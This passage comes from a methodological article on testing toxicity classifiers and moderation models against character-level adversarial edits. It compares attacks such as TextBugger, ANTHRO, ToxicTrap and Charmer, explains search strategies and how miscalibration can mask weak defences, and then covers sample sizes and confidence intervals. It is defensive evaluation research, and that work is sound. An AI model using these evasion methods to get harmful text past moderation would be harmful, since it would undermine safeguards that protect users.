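| | Distilled attack | ANTHRO | TextBugger | ToxicTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 2019 | 2022 | 2018 | 2023 |
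| Permitted changes | Character replacements | Spellings that people have used | Character edits and similar words | Character edits and synonyms |
| Target | Perspective | BERT classifier | Perspective | BERT classifier |
| Sample | 136 toxic comments | 200 toxic comments, drawn three times | Comments from a collection that is half toxic | Up to 2,042 offensive or hateful tweets |
| Meaning of success | Score leaves the "toxic" band above 0.7 | Detected text becomes non-toxic | Predicted label changes | Detected text becomes benign |
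| Success rate | 42% | 72% | 60% | 72% |
| Extent | 5.0 replacements on average | At most one edit per altered word | 5.6% of words on average | 19% of words on average |
| Check on meaning | People rated 88% of altered texts toxic, against 90% of unaltered ones | People compared its texts with TextBugger's | People labelled 95% of altered texts correctly | Automatic similarity test |

These success rates do not show which attack is strongest. Two of them are for Perspective, but Gil and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, while Li and colleagues in effect used 0.5. An attack must lower a toxic comment's score further to get below 0.5. TextBugger's definition of success also includes harmless texts that the classifier labels toxic after the attack. The 42% is a share of all 136 comments, including any that Perspective did not label toxic before the attack. If Perspective had missed ten of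 them, the rate among the rest would be about 45%.

Success rates also depend on the classifier. ToxicTrap succeeded 72% of the time on tweets but about 99% of the time on two classifiers of Wikipedia comments. Bespalov and colleagues limited changes to 10% of the words, yet successful attacks on tweets altered 19% on average, possibly because a single word can make up more than 10% of a short tweet.

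Success rates for mixed attacks are also a poor measure of how well character edits work. With synonyms alone, ToxicTrap succeeded on 66.7% of tweets and on 96.8% of comments for one of the Wikipedia classifiers. Adding character edits raised these rates to only 72.2% and 99.3%. Some of the synonym successes were not real. In one printed example, the program replaced an insult with "child", so the classifier was correct to give the text a low score.

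Li and colleagues also ran DeepWordBug, which changes only characters, against Perspective. It succeeded on 33.5% of texts, compared with 60.1% for TextBugger. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of TextBugger's synonyms, because TextBugger also tests several edits for each influential word and keeps the best, while DeepWordBug picks one at random.

The success rate of a character-level attack can depend on how the classifier prepares its input. Le and colleagues tested an attack that adds accents to letters. It succeeded on 8% of toxic comments with BERT, which removes accents by default, and on all of them with RoBERTa, which does not. When they removed the accents before the text reached RoBERTa, the rate fell to 9%.

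The human checks measured different things. Gil and colleagues asked people whether the altered comments were toxic, but used texts from another version of their attack. The check on TextBugger covered only successful attacks and included film reviews as well as toxic comments. Le and colleagues asked raters which of two altered texts better preserved the original's meaning. The raters preferred ANTHRO's texts to TextBugger's, but this comparison does not show how many of ANTHRO's texts remain toxic.

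Le and colleagues also checked whether people use the spellings the attacks produce. For five offensive words, 82% of ANTHRO's spellings had been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters, compared with 52% of TextBugger's. ANTHRO had an advantage because its source texts included Reddit comments. Still, for testing how a classifier handles spellings people already use, searching among those spellings is more informative than searching among all possible edits.

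### Newer moderation models

These results are mostly of historical interest because the attacks targeted early versions of Perspective and small classifiers that researchers trained themselves, while many sites now moderate with larger language models. Later studies include such models, but their attacks do not search for the best change directly against them.

*Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) compares accuracy before and after several kinds of alteration for Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama 3, ChatGPT and other detectors. Accuracy fell by 10 to 45 percentage points, and OpenAI's service was only 50.8% accurate on text with look-alike characters. The study did not search for the change that worked best against each detector, and neither did the tests of newer models described earlier. Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard and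 other systems texts that had fooled different classifiers, and Wang and colleagues (2026) used preset alterations.

A direct search might succeed considerably more often. Li and colleagues took texts that had fooled their own classifiers and submitted them to Perspective, where 23% to 38% succeeded, compared with 60% when they searched on Perspective itself. If the same holds for newer models, the results from transferred texts understate how often an attacker with direct access could succeed.

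In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a search-based attack called Charmer directly on two language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Charmer changes only characters, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the models were classifying text by sentiment and similar properties, not toxicity, and both are now old. None of these studies reports a success rate for a search-based attack on a current moderation model.

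### Why average edits are not a success curve

Many papers report a success rate together with the average number of edits in the successful attacks. Some of those attacks may have used more edits than the average, so "70% success with 2.6 edits" does not mean that 70% of attacks succeed within a budget of two or three edits.

Suppose a tester attacks ten detected texts with a budget of five edits. The smallest numbers of edits that work are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other three texts survive. Counting how many texts the classifier misses at each budget gives a success curve:

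| Edit budget | Texts missed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The seven successful attacks used 18 edits in total, an average of 2.6 each. But the success rate is only 40% with a budget of two edits and 50% with three, and it doesn't reach 70% until the budget is five.

The average number of edits can even fall when a classifier improves, because it leaves out texts on which the attack fails. If an update protects the texts that needed four and five edits, the attack success rate at a budget of five falls from 70% to 50%, while the average falls from 2.6 edits to 1.8. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the classifier had become easier to fool.

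The average also depends on the edit limit. With a limit of two edits, the same ten texts would give an average of 1.5. The median is more useful here because it can include the survivors, which are known only to need more than five edits. When the texts are sorted by the number of edits they need, the fifth and sixth need three and four, so the median is 3.5. If more than half of the texts survived, the tester could say only that the median was above five.

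An average can also combine two very different groups. On the classifier that Gil and colleagues trained, the distilled attack needed an average of 5.05 replacements, but only 1.88 for the roughly 85% of comments without repeated profanity. The other 15% must have averaged about 23, so hardly any comment was close to the overall average. Gil and colleagues avoid this problem by also plotting the share of comments that their classifier still detected after each number of replacements.

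Their figure of 5.0 replacements for Perspective is harder to interpret, because the program stopped when their own classifier scored a comment below 0.5, without checking Perspective's score. Five is therefore the average number of replacements needed to fool their classifier. Some comments might have fooled Perspective with fewer replacements, and some that failed might have succeeded with one more.

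### When a larger budget must help

With preset alteration, success can fall as the extent grows. With a searched attack, it cannot fall if two conditions hold: a larger budget includes every option that a smaller one allows, and the search checks all of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues define the options for an original text S as

S_k = {S′ : d(S, S′) ≤ k}

where d is edit distance and k is the budget. Any text within two edits of the original is also within three, so S_3 contains everything in S_2. If one of the texts in S_2 escapes detection, a complete search of S_3 will find it too.

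Searching every possible version of a text quickly becomes impractical as the number of allowed edits grows. For "What a stupid idea, you moron", which has 29 characters, and an alphabet of 96 characters, their formulas give an upper limit of 5,723 versions within one edit and more than 8 billion within five. At 1,000 versions a second, scoring 8 billion would take over three months.

Charmer therefore uses a greedy search, which finds the best single edit it can, keeps it, and looks for the next. This can miss a combination that works. Suppose a comment scores 0.90 and the attack can make two of three possible edits to bring it below the threshold of 0.80. Edit A alone lowers the score to 0.84, while B or C alone lowers it to 0.87. Adding B or C to A gives 0.82, but B and C together give 0.74. A greedy search starts with A and fails, although B and C would have succeeded.

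A beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly edited texts at each step. Gil and colleagues' gradient-based search needed 13.8 replacements on average when it kept only the best text, and 4.6 when it kept five. Bespalov and colleagues compared two searches on the same tweet classifier, with the same permitted changes. The greedy search succeeded 72% of the time and the beam search 90%, but the beam search used about nine times as many queries.

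A greedy search can still give a curve that never falls, as long as a larger budget lets the same run continue. The curve can fall if the program starts a new search at each budget and has only a fixed number of tries. Suppose a text has 100 versions with one edit, one of which escapes detection. A program that tries all 100 is certain to succeed. With a budget of two edits, there might be 5,000 versions, 50 of which escape. If the program now tries 100 at random, it finds one that escapes only about 63% of the time, even though more of them exist.

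Boucher and colleagues ran a separate search at each budget with the same number of candidates, so their success rates would not necessarily rise with the budget. Using more queries does not guarantee a higher success rate either. Bespalov and colleagues also tried a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate texts. On one Wikipedia classifier, it used about 18 times as many queries as the greedy search but succeeded on 93% of texts, compared with 99% for the greedy search.

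The measured success rate also depends on how the edit budget is defined. If the budget is exactly three edits instead of at most three, a text that evades the classifier after two edits may have no successful version with three. Checking only whether the final text keeps its meaning can cause a similar problem. A program that keeps lowering the toxicity score after it has succeeded may replace a readable version with an unreadable one, which the tester then rejects.

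A tester can avoid these reversals by carrying successes forward to larger budgets. If the search gets a text past the classifier within two edits, and people still read the result as toxic, the text also counts as a success at budgets of three, four and five edits.

### When a failed search looks like robustness

A search can fail because no permitted edit works or because the program missed one that does. Both failures count the same in the success rate, so a change that only makes working edits harder to find can look like an improvement in the classifier.

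Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this by changing only how a classifier expresses its confidence. A classifier typically computes a raw value for each label, then converts these values into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

Here l_c is the raw value for label c, the sum runs over all labels, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A low temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 but does not change which label is highest.

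Suppose the raw values for "toxic" and "harmless" are 3 and 1, and an edit changes them to 2.5 and 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "toxic" falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the program can detect that the edit helped. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability rounds to 1.00 both before and after the edit, so the program can barely detect the improvement, even though the edit brought the text just as close to being classified as harmless.

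Raina and colleagues used DeepWordBug to attack classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. An ordinary classifier correctly labelled 89% of unaltered reviews and 20% of attacked ones. When they lowered its temperature, its accuracy under attack rose to 66%, although it gave every text the same label as before. The attack success rate therefore appeared to fall from 77% to 26%.

They then ran the search on a copy of the classifier whose temperature they had reset to give realistic probabilities, and submitted the resulting texts to the overconfident version. Its accuracy fell to 22%, so the first search had failed to find edits that would have succeeded.

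This can also happen by accident. One training method meant to make classifiers more robust also made them extremely confident, and their accuracy under attack was 67% before the same check and 23% after it. Training the ordinary classifier at a high temperature, which encourages it to separate the labels more widely, did make it more robust. Its accuracy under attack, measured after the check, rose from 21% to 35%.

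The same problem could affect a toxicity classifier that gives nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, or a language model that returns only a verdict. The tester can run the search on a recalibrated copy, as Raina and colleagues did, or use a method that doesn't rely on small score changes. Texts that fooled another classifier are a useful extra test, although in their experiments these lowered accuracy less than a search on the recalibrated copy.

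Reusing old texts is a particular problem when testing a defence. Li and colleagues found that a spelling checker cut TextBugger's success against Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%. They also found that retraining one of their own classifiers on altered texts cut the share of the attack's texts that fooled it from 94.8% to 11.0%. In both cases, the texts came from searches on the undefended system. An attacker facing the defended system could search for edits that the defence does not handle.

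Bespalov and colleagues ran a new search on their retrained tweet classifier, and ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 72% to 11%. This is better evidence of a real improvement, though a beam search might still find edits that their greedy search missed.

The choice of permitted edits can also make a defence look better than it is. Abad Rocamora and colleagues examined programs that correct typing errors before classification. Under the restrictions these defences rely on, such as not adding or removing spaces, an attack succeeded 0.96% of the time. Relaxing one restriction raised this to 98.09%.

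A tester who gets a low success rate should therefore run the same search on a classifier already known to be weak. If it fails there too, the search is probably at fault. The tester can also allow more queries and check whether the success rate keeps rising. If several methods are available, the tester should count a text as missed if any of them succeeds within the query limit. Even then, the result is a lower bound on how often a better search would succeed.

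## Choosing how many texts to test

The number of texts a study needs depends on what the tester wants to claim. The table gives rough sample sizes for four common claims about the attack success rate, assuming that the texts are independent and that the classifier detected all of them before they were altered.

| Claim | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| The success rate is known to within 5 percentage points | 385 |
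| One kind of alteration succeeds 60% of the time and another 50% | 388 for each kind, or about 155 if both use the same texts |
| The alteration succeeds less than 1% of the time | 299, with no successes |
| The success curve is known to within 7 points at each alteration rate | 196, all altered at every rate |

### Estimating one rate

Suppose the true success rate is p and the tester draws n texts at random. The measured rate varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. In about 95% of samples, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. That distance is the margin of error, d, and solving for n gives

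n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / d²

The tester doesn't know p in advance. But p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so a sample planned for 0.5 is large enough whatever the true rate is.

| Margin of error | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 81 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 323 | 139 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 897 | 385 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many texts. If half of the alterations succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63% with 50 texts and from 44% to 56% with 250. A 50% success rate on 50 texts is therefore consistent with a true rate of either 40% or 60%.

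A margin of 5 points is too coarse when successes are rare. Measuring a success rate of 2% to within 1 point takes 753 texts. These sample sizes include only texts the classifier detected before the attack, so if it detects 80% of toxic comments, a tester who needs 385 detected texts must start with about 482 toxic comments.

Some evaluations test whether the success rate exceeds a fixed limit. NIST's *Sample sizes required* works through the calculation for defective products, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose an operator tolerates a success rate of 10% and wants a 90% chance of detecting a true rate of 20%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The operator needs 102 texts, or 112 with a correction for successes coming in whole numbers.

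### Comparing two rates

To compare two kinds of alteration, a tester needs enough texts to distinguish a real difference from chance. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if, when the true rates were equal, a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers often treat 80% power as the minimum (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*).

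If each kind of alteration gets its own sample, the number of texts for each is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average. *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator* credits this formula to Fleiss (1981). The 1.96 sets the standard for significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of meeting it. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives (1.379 + 0.589)² / 0.01, or 388 texts for each alteration and 776 in total.

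The number of texts needed depends mostly on the size of the difference to be detected. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 389 texts per group for this comparison, one more than the formula gives, but only 95 for 50% against 70%. The tester should therefore choose the smallest difference that would affect a decision, such as which defence to install, and use enough texts to detect it.

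A study with too few texts can exaggerate the differences it detects. With 97 texts per group, the power to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 60% is only 29%. An observed difference must reach about 14 points to be significant, so a study that detected the true 10-point difference would overstate it by about 40% or more. Card and colleagues call this exaggeration Type-M error (M for magnitude). They examined 57 claims of improvement on a set of language-understanding tests and estimated that only 46% came from comparisons with adequate power.

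Applying both alterations to the same texts makes the comparison much more efficient. Some texts resist both alterations and others yield to both, and neither group affects the difference between the two rates. The difference depends only on the texts where one alteration succeeds and the other fails. If D is the share of such texts and δ is the difference between the two rates, the required number is

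n = [1.96 √D + 0.84 √(D − δ²)]² / δ²

according to *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, which credits the formula to Connor (1987). Suppose 15% of texts escape detection only under the second alteration and 5% only under the first. Then D is 0.20, δ is 0.10, and the tester needs about 155 texts. The requirement grows as the outcomes disagree more often, even though the difference between the rates stays at 10 points.

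| Escape only under the second alteration | Escape only under the first | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 25% | 15% | 312 |
| 30% | 20% | 391 |

The last row shows what a tester would see if the two outcomes were unrelated and the rates were 50% and 60%. In that case, pairing does not make the comparison more precise, but the study still needs only half as many texts as one with separate samples.

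The same reasoning applies when two classifiers score the same altered texts. In an example from Card and colleagues, one model is 2 points more accurate than another and the two agree on 90% of items. A test of 500 items has about 25% power, and one of 2,000 has nearly 80%. If the models agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 items would be enough.

### Ruling out a frequent failure

A good defence, or a mild alteration such as changing capitals, may produce no successes at all. The true rate need not be zero, but the tester can work out how high it could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent texts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

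(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. No successes in 30 texts gives an upper bound of about 10%, and none in 300 gives about 1%. A two-sided 95% interval for 300 texts has a slightly higher upper limit of 1.2%.

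A test plan that allows no successful attacks can easily fail a good classifier. Suppose the tester wants to show that the success rate is below 1%, which takes 299 texts without a success. If the true rate is 0.5%, the claim is correct, but the chance of seeing no successes is only 22%. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Allowing one success makes a good classifier more likely to pass but raises the requirement to 473 texts.

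Comparing two rare rates takes even more texts. Kaur calculates that a two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. A few hundred texts can therefore support the claim that a defended classifier rarely misses altered insults, but not that it misses half as many as another good classifier.

### Several versions of each text

Testers often make several altered versions of each text, because a program can produce them with almost no effort. But versions of the same text tend to share an outcome, a problem called clustering. The correlation between their outcomes, ρ, is 0 if two versions of the same text share an outcome no more often than versions of different texts do, and 1 if they always share one. When the overall success rate is 50% and ρ is 0.6, two versions of the same text have the same outcome 80% of the time.

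With m versions of each text, every result is correlated with m − 1 others. This multiplies the variance of the pooled success rate by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Testing five versions of each of 300 texts gives 1,500 results. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6, or 3.4, so the 1,500 results carry about as much information on the pooled rate as 441 independent ones. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points instead of the correct 4.7.

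| Versions of each of 300 texts | Independent results they are worth, ρ = 0.1 | Same, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 545 | 375 |
| 5 | 1,071 | 441 |
| 10 | 1,579 | 469 |
| Unlimited | 3,000 | 500 |

As more versions of each text are tested, the effective sample size approaches the number of texts divided by ρ, the correlation between results for versions of the same text. With 300 texts and a correlation of 0.6, that limit is 500, so scoring 1,500 different texts once each would be far more informative than scoring any number of versions of the 300.

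Clustering is often strong in real evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on a test of 250 maths questions, each translated into several languages to make 2,500 items. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that treated all the items as independent, so the test was only as precise as one with about 700 independent items. Testing the same comment altered in ten ways creates a similar problem.

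*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) kept the number of maths problems at 100 and varied how many templates they came from. The score's standard deviation over repeated draws was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so raising the number of problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. For coding tasks from the same software project, the correlation was about 0.03. A tester therefore has to estimate the correlation, ρ, for the texts and alterations being tested.

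Different texts can be clustered too. For example, 200 comments might contain only ten distinct insults, each in 20 comments. If the results for comments with the same insult have a correlation of just 0.1, the 200 comments give as much information as about 69 independent ones. Sampling new insults would help more than sampling more comments with the same ten.

The best number of versions also depends on cost. If adding a text costs C and adding a version costs c, the number of versions that gives the most precise pooled rate for a fixed budget is

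m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose finding and labelling a new comment costs nine times as much as making, scoring and checking another version. The best number of versions per comment is then two or three if ρ is 0.6, and nine if ρ is 0.1.

For a pooled rate, the tester should usually add texts first, then add versions of each text once suitable texts run out or become expensive. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) supports this order for a general-knowledge test, where differences among questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Once a plan used every available question, averaging over several prompt wordings left about half as much error as using one wording. Versions are essential if the claim is about the versions themselves, such as how often at least one of ten tries succeeds.

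Testers also have to state whether a count refers to texts or versions. Kaur gives an example from the documentation for Anthropic's language model Claude 2. The company drew five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that did so. The company did not report how many responses were judged this harmful, so their share is unknown.

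### Alteration rates and the mix of texts

A success curve uses every text at every rate, so 200 texts give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at each rate. Dividing the texts among four rates would leave 50 for each and increase the margin to 14 points. Chance differences among the four groups could also distort the curve's shape.

Testing rates that are very close together adds little. If 20% of texts change outcome between two rates, 200 texts give 80% power to detect a difference in success of about 9 points, but are too few to reliably detect a difference of 3 points.

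Comparing many pairs of rates also makes it more likely that at least one difference will be significant by chance. The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison in advance. If the tester instead plans three comparisons and divides the 5% error allowance equally among them, the earlier paired example needs 207 texts rather than 155.

A random sample may by chance contain too few long comments or threats. To prevent this, the tester can use stratified sampling, which means grouping the available texts by length and type of abuse, then sampling from each group in proportion to its size. If 15% of toxic comments on a site are threats, a sample of 200 would include 30. This gives threats the right weight in the overall rate, but the margin of error for threats alone is 18 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 97 threats.

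A tester who includes extra texts from a small group must weight the results by each group's actual share. Suppose 80% of a site's toxic comments are short and 20% are long, and alteration succeeds on 60% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones. A sample with 100 of each would give a raw success rate of 45%, but the rate for the site is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%.

In this example, stratified sampling in proportion to group size narrows the overall margin only slightly, from 6.9 points to 6.7, because length predicts the outcome only weakly. Grouping by a better predictor helps more. Qiu grouped coding tasks by how often other systems solved them and weighted the results accordingly, which reduced the standard deviation of a 40-task score to about 5.5 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks without weighting. A tester could similarly group comments by how often their altered versions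 fool other classifiers.

### Pilots, exclusions and stopping rules

A pilot is a small trial run that supplies the numbers the formulas need, including the share of texts that change outcome between conditions, the share that raters will reject, and ρ. Qiu recommends piloting several problems from each of at least 15 source questions. With six source questions, predictions of how much clustering would increase the standard deviation ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high in most trials. With 15, they ranged from 11% too low to 16% too high. For altered comments, this suggests a pilot with several versions of each of at least 15 comments. The tester should keep all versions of those comments out of the main study.

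A pilot is much less useful for predicting the success rate itself, since 20 comments give a margin of 22 points. The tester can instead calculate power for a range of plausible rates. If no formula fits the design, Card and colleagues recommend simulation:

1. Choose the statistical test that the study will use.
2. Write a program that generates invented results under the assumed rates and correlations.
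3. Generate thousands of studies of the planned size and run the test on each.
4. Count the share that find a significant difference in the right direction, which is the power.

The software library *evalci* (2026) performs both kinds of calculation for comparisons of language models, using a formula or a simulation.

The plan must also allow for texts that the tester will later exclude. A tester who needs 200 usable texts and expects to exclude 20% should start with 200/0.8, or 250. Adding 20% to 200 would give only 240, of which 192 would remain. The share excluded may grow with the alteration rate, as more insults become unreadable, so the tester should use the share expected at the highest rate planned.

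Finally, the tester needs a rule for when to stop. Card and colleagues warn that anyone who keeps collecting data until a result is significant will eventually get one. If two alterations have the same true success rate, and the tester checks for significance five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 14%.

The same problem affects tests that require zero successes. Suppose a tester plans to pass a classifier if no attack succeeds on 299 texts. One succeeds, so the tester extends the study to 473 texts and will pass the classifier if no more succeed. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of passing at one stage or the other is 7.6%, compared with 5% for either plan alone.

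The simplest rule is to fix the number of usable texts in advance and analyse the results once. A study that needs to check its results early can use a stricter significance level for those checks. *Assessing the effectiveness and cost effectiveness of subcutaneous nerve stimulation*, the plan for a back-pain treatment trial, schedules checks after 140 and 220 patients at a significance level of 1%, and a final analysis at 3%, to keep the overall error rate at 5%. Stopping because money has run out does not bias the result, as long as the decision doesn't depend on how many alterations have succeeded.

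### A plan for 200 comments

Suppose a news site's operator wants to know how often random character changes hide toxic comments from its classifier at a threshold of 0.8. The operator plans to take 200 comments the classifier originally detected and alter 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the characters in each. The chance of changing at least one letter in a five-letter insult rises from about 23% at the lowest rate to 92% at the highest, so the four rates should cover most of the curve.

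The operator takes last year's comments of at least 20 characters, since a rate of 5% would mean less than one edit in shorter ones, then groups them by length and type of abuse and shuffles each group. Raters check each comment in turn, and the classifier scores those they consider toxic, until each group has its share of 220 detected comments. If raters confirm 90% of the comments already labelled toxic and the classifier detects 80% of those, this takes about 306 labelled comments. Twenty of the 220 are for a pilot, with five versions of each at every rate, and the other 200 are for the main study.

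In the main study, a program replaces randomly chosen characters in each comment with random letters, making one version at each rate. Each heavier version keeps the changes in the lighter ones. This produces 800 altered texts, but the estimate at each rate still comes from 200 comments. Its margin of error is about 7 percentage points if the success rate is near 50% and 5.5 points if it is near 20% or 80%.

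Three raters who have not seen the originals judge every altered text that the classifier missed, mixed with some that it detected and some harmless comments. If at least two raters consider a missed text no longer toxic, the attack counts as failed, so the denominator stays at 200. If the operator also wanted the miss rate among texts that remain toxic, raters would have to judge all 800 altered texts. If they found 30% of those at the heaviest rate no longer toxic, 140 would remain and the margin there would widen to about 8 points. Keeping the margin at 7 points would require starting with 280 comments.

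The operator also alters 200 harmless comments at the same four rates. If the classifier flags about 5% of them, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

The main comparison is between the 10% and 20% alteration rates. If 15% of comments escape detection only at the higher rate and 5% only at the lower one, testing 200 comments gives about 89% power to detect the difference. Two hundred comments are too few to show that light alteration succeeds less than 1% of the time, because the upper bound on its success rate would be 1.5% even if no attack succeeded.

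## Analysing the results and reporting uncertainty

Suppose the operator carries out the plan for 200 comments and gets these invented results.

| Alteration rate | Successes | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| 10% | 62 of 200 | 31% | 25.0% to 37.7% |
| 20% | 104 of 200 | 52% | 45.1% to 58.8% |
| 40% | 130 of 200 | 65% | 58.2% to 71.3% |

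Each interval describes one rate on its own. The same 200 comments appear in every row, so comparing two rows takes a different calculation.

### An interval for each rate

The best-known method, the simple normal interval, is the measured rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval computes the standard error from the measured success rate, p̂, which makes it unreliable when p̂ is close to 0 or 1. If no alteration succeeds in a test of 200 comments, p̂ and the standard error are both 0 and the interval has no width, even though 200 comments can't prove that the classifier never fails.

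The Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from p itself. For x successes in n texts, and with z = 1.96, the limits are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For 30 successes in 200, this gives 15.66% ± 4.95 points, or 10.7% to 20.6%. The midpoint is slightly closer to 50% than the measured 15% is, and roughly equals the rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data.

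The exact interval, used earlier for runs of pure successes, is the third common choice. The table compares all three for 200 texts.

| Successes | Simple normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 30 | 10.1% to 19.9% | 10.7% to 20.6% | 10.4% to 20.7% |
| 198 | 97.6% to 100.4% | 96.4% to 99.7% | 96.4% to 99.9% |
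| 200 | 100% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% | 98.2% to 100% |

For the four success rates in the study, the choice of interval moves the limits by less than a percentage point. It matters more for the 200 harmless comments. If the classifier flags two of them, the simple interval includes impossible negative rates and stops at 2.4%, while the other two extend to 3.6%.

### Disagreements over the best interval

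An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but the simple normal interval often falls short, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. With 100 trials, its coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

A larger sample can make coverage worse. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one success. The upper limit of their interval is just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate.

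Miller nevertheless recommends the simple method for language model evaluations, arguing that averages of many independent scores closely follow a normal curve. One of Miller's worked examples applies it to a test with only 164 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates, and with 100 items the simple 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average. Wilson intervals did well at every sample size they tried.

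Bayesian intervals did too. They are calculated by assuming that every possible rate is equally likely and then updating on the data. For 30 successes in 200, the Bayesian interval is also 10.7% to 20.6%. Its meaning is different, since it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the starting assumption is right.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple interval for thousands of items but decline to name a cutoff. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that no cutoff based on sample size alone would be safe, because at a true rate of 0.5%, even 1,876 trials give only 89.8% coverage. A tester whose classifier rarely fails should avoid the simple interval even with a large sample.

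Statisticians also disagree about the exact interval. Its coverage never falls below 95% but is often much higher, so Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative". In comments printed with their article, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta reply that too much coverage is better than too little, and George Casella writes that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". All three prefer newer exact methods that still guarantee at least 95% coverage but give shorter intervals.

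The Wilson interval does not guarantee its nominal coverage, which can drop to about 84% when the true rate is extremely low. With 200 texts, this happens when the true rate is just below 0.09%. A single success then gives a lower limit of 0.09%, so the interval misses the true rate in the roughly 16% of samples that contain one or more successes.

The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a success curve like this one, because nobody will act on a difference of half a percentage point. The exact interval is better for claiming that a failure rate is below a safety limit, where guaranteed coverage justifies the extra width.

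### Comparing two alteration rates

The operator's planned main comparison is between 10% and 20%, and the intervals for these two rates are far apart, so the difference is clear. The intervals for 20% and 40% overlap between 58.2% and 58.8%, so the last increase could be due to chance. To check, the operator has to compare each comment's outcome at both rates.

| | Fails at 40% | Succeeds at 40% |
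|---|---|---|
| Fails at 20% | 56 | 40 |
| Succeeds at 20% | 14 | 90 |

The 14 comments in the lower left are those on which heavier alteration backfired, for example because raters no longer recognised the insult.

Only the 54 comments whose outcome changed affect the comparison. If the true success rates were equal, these would be equally likely to go either way, so about 27 would succeed only at 40%. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

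(40 − 14)² / (40 + 14) = 676/54 = 12.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the true rates were equal, a value of 12.5 or more would occur about once in 2,500 studies.

The test shows that the rates differ, and a paired interval shows by how much. With b comments succeeding only at the higher rate and c only at the lower one, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

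√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

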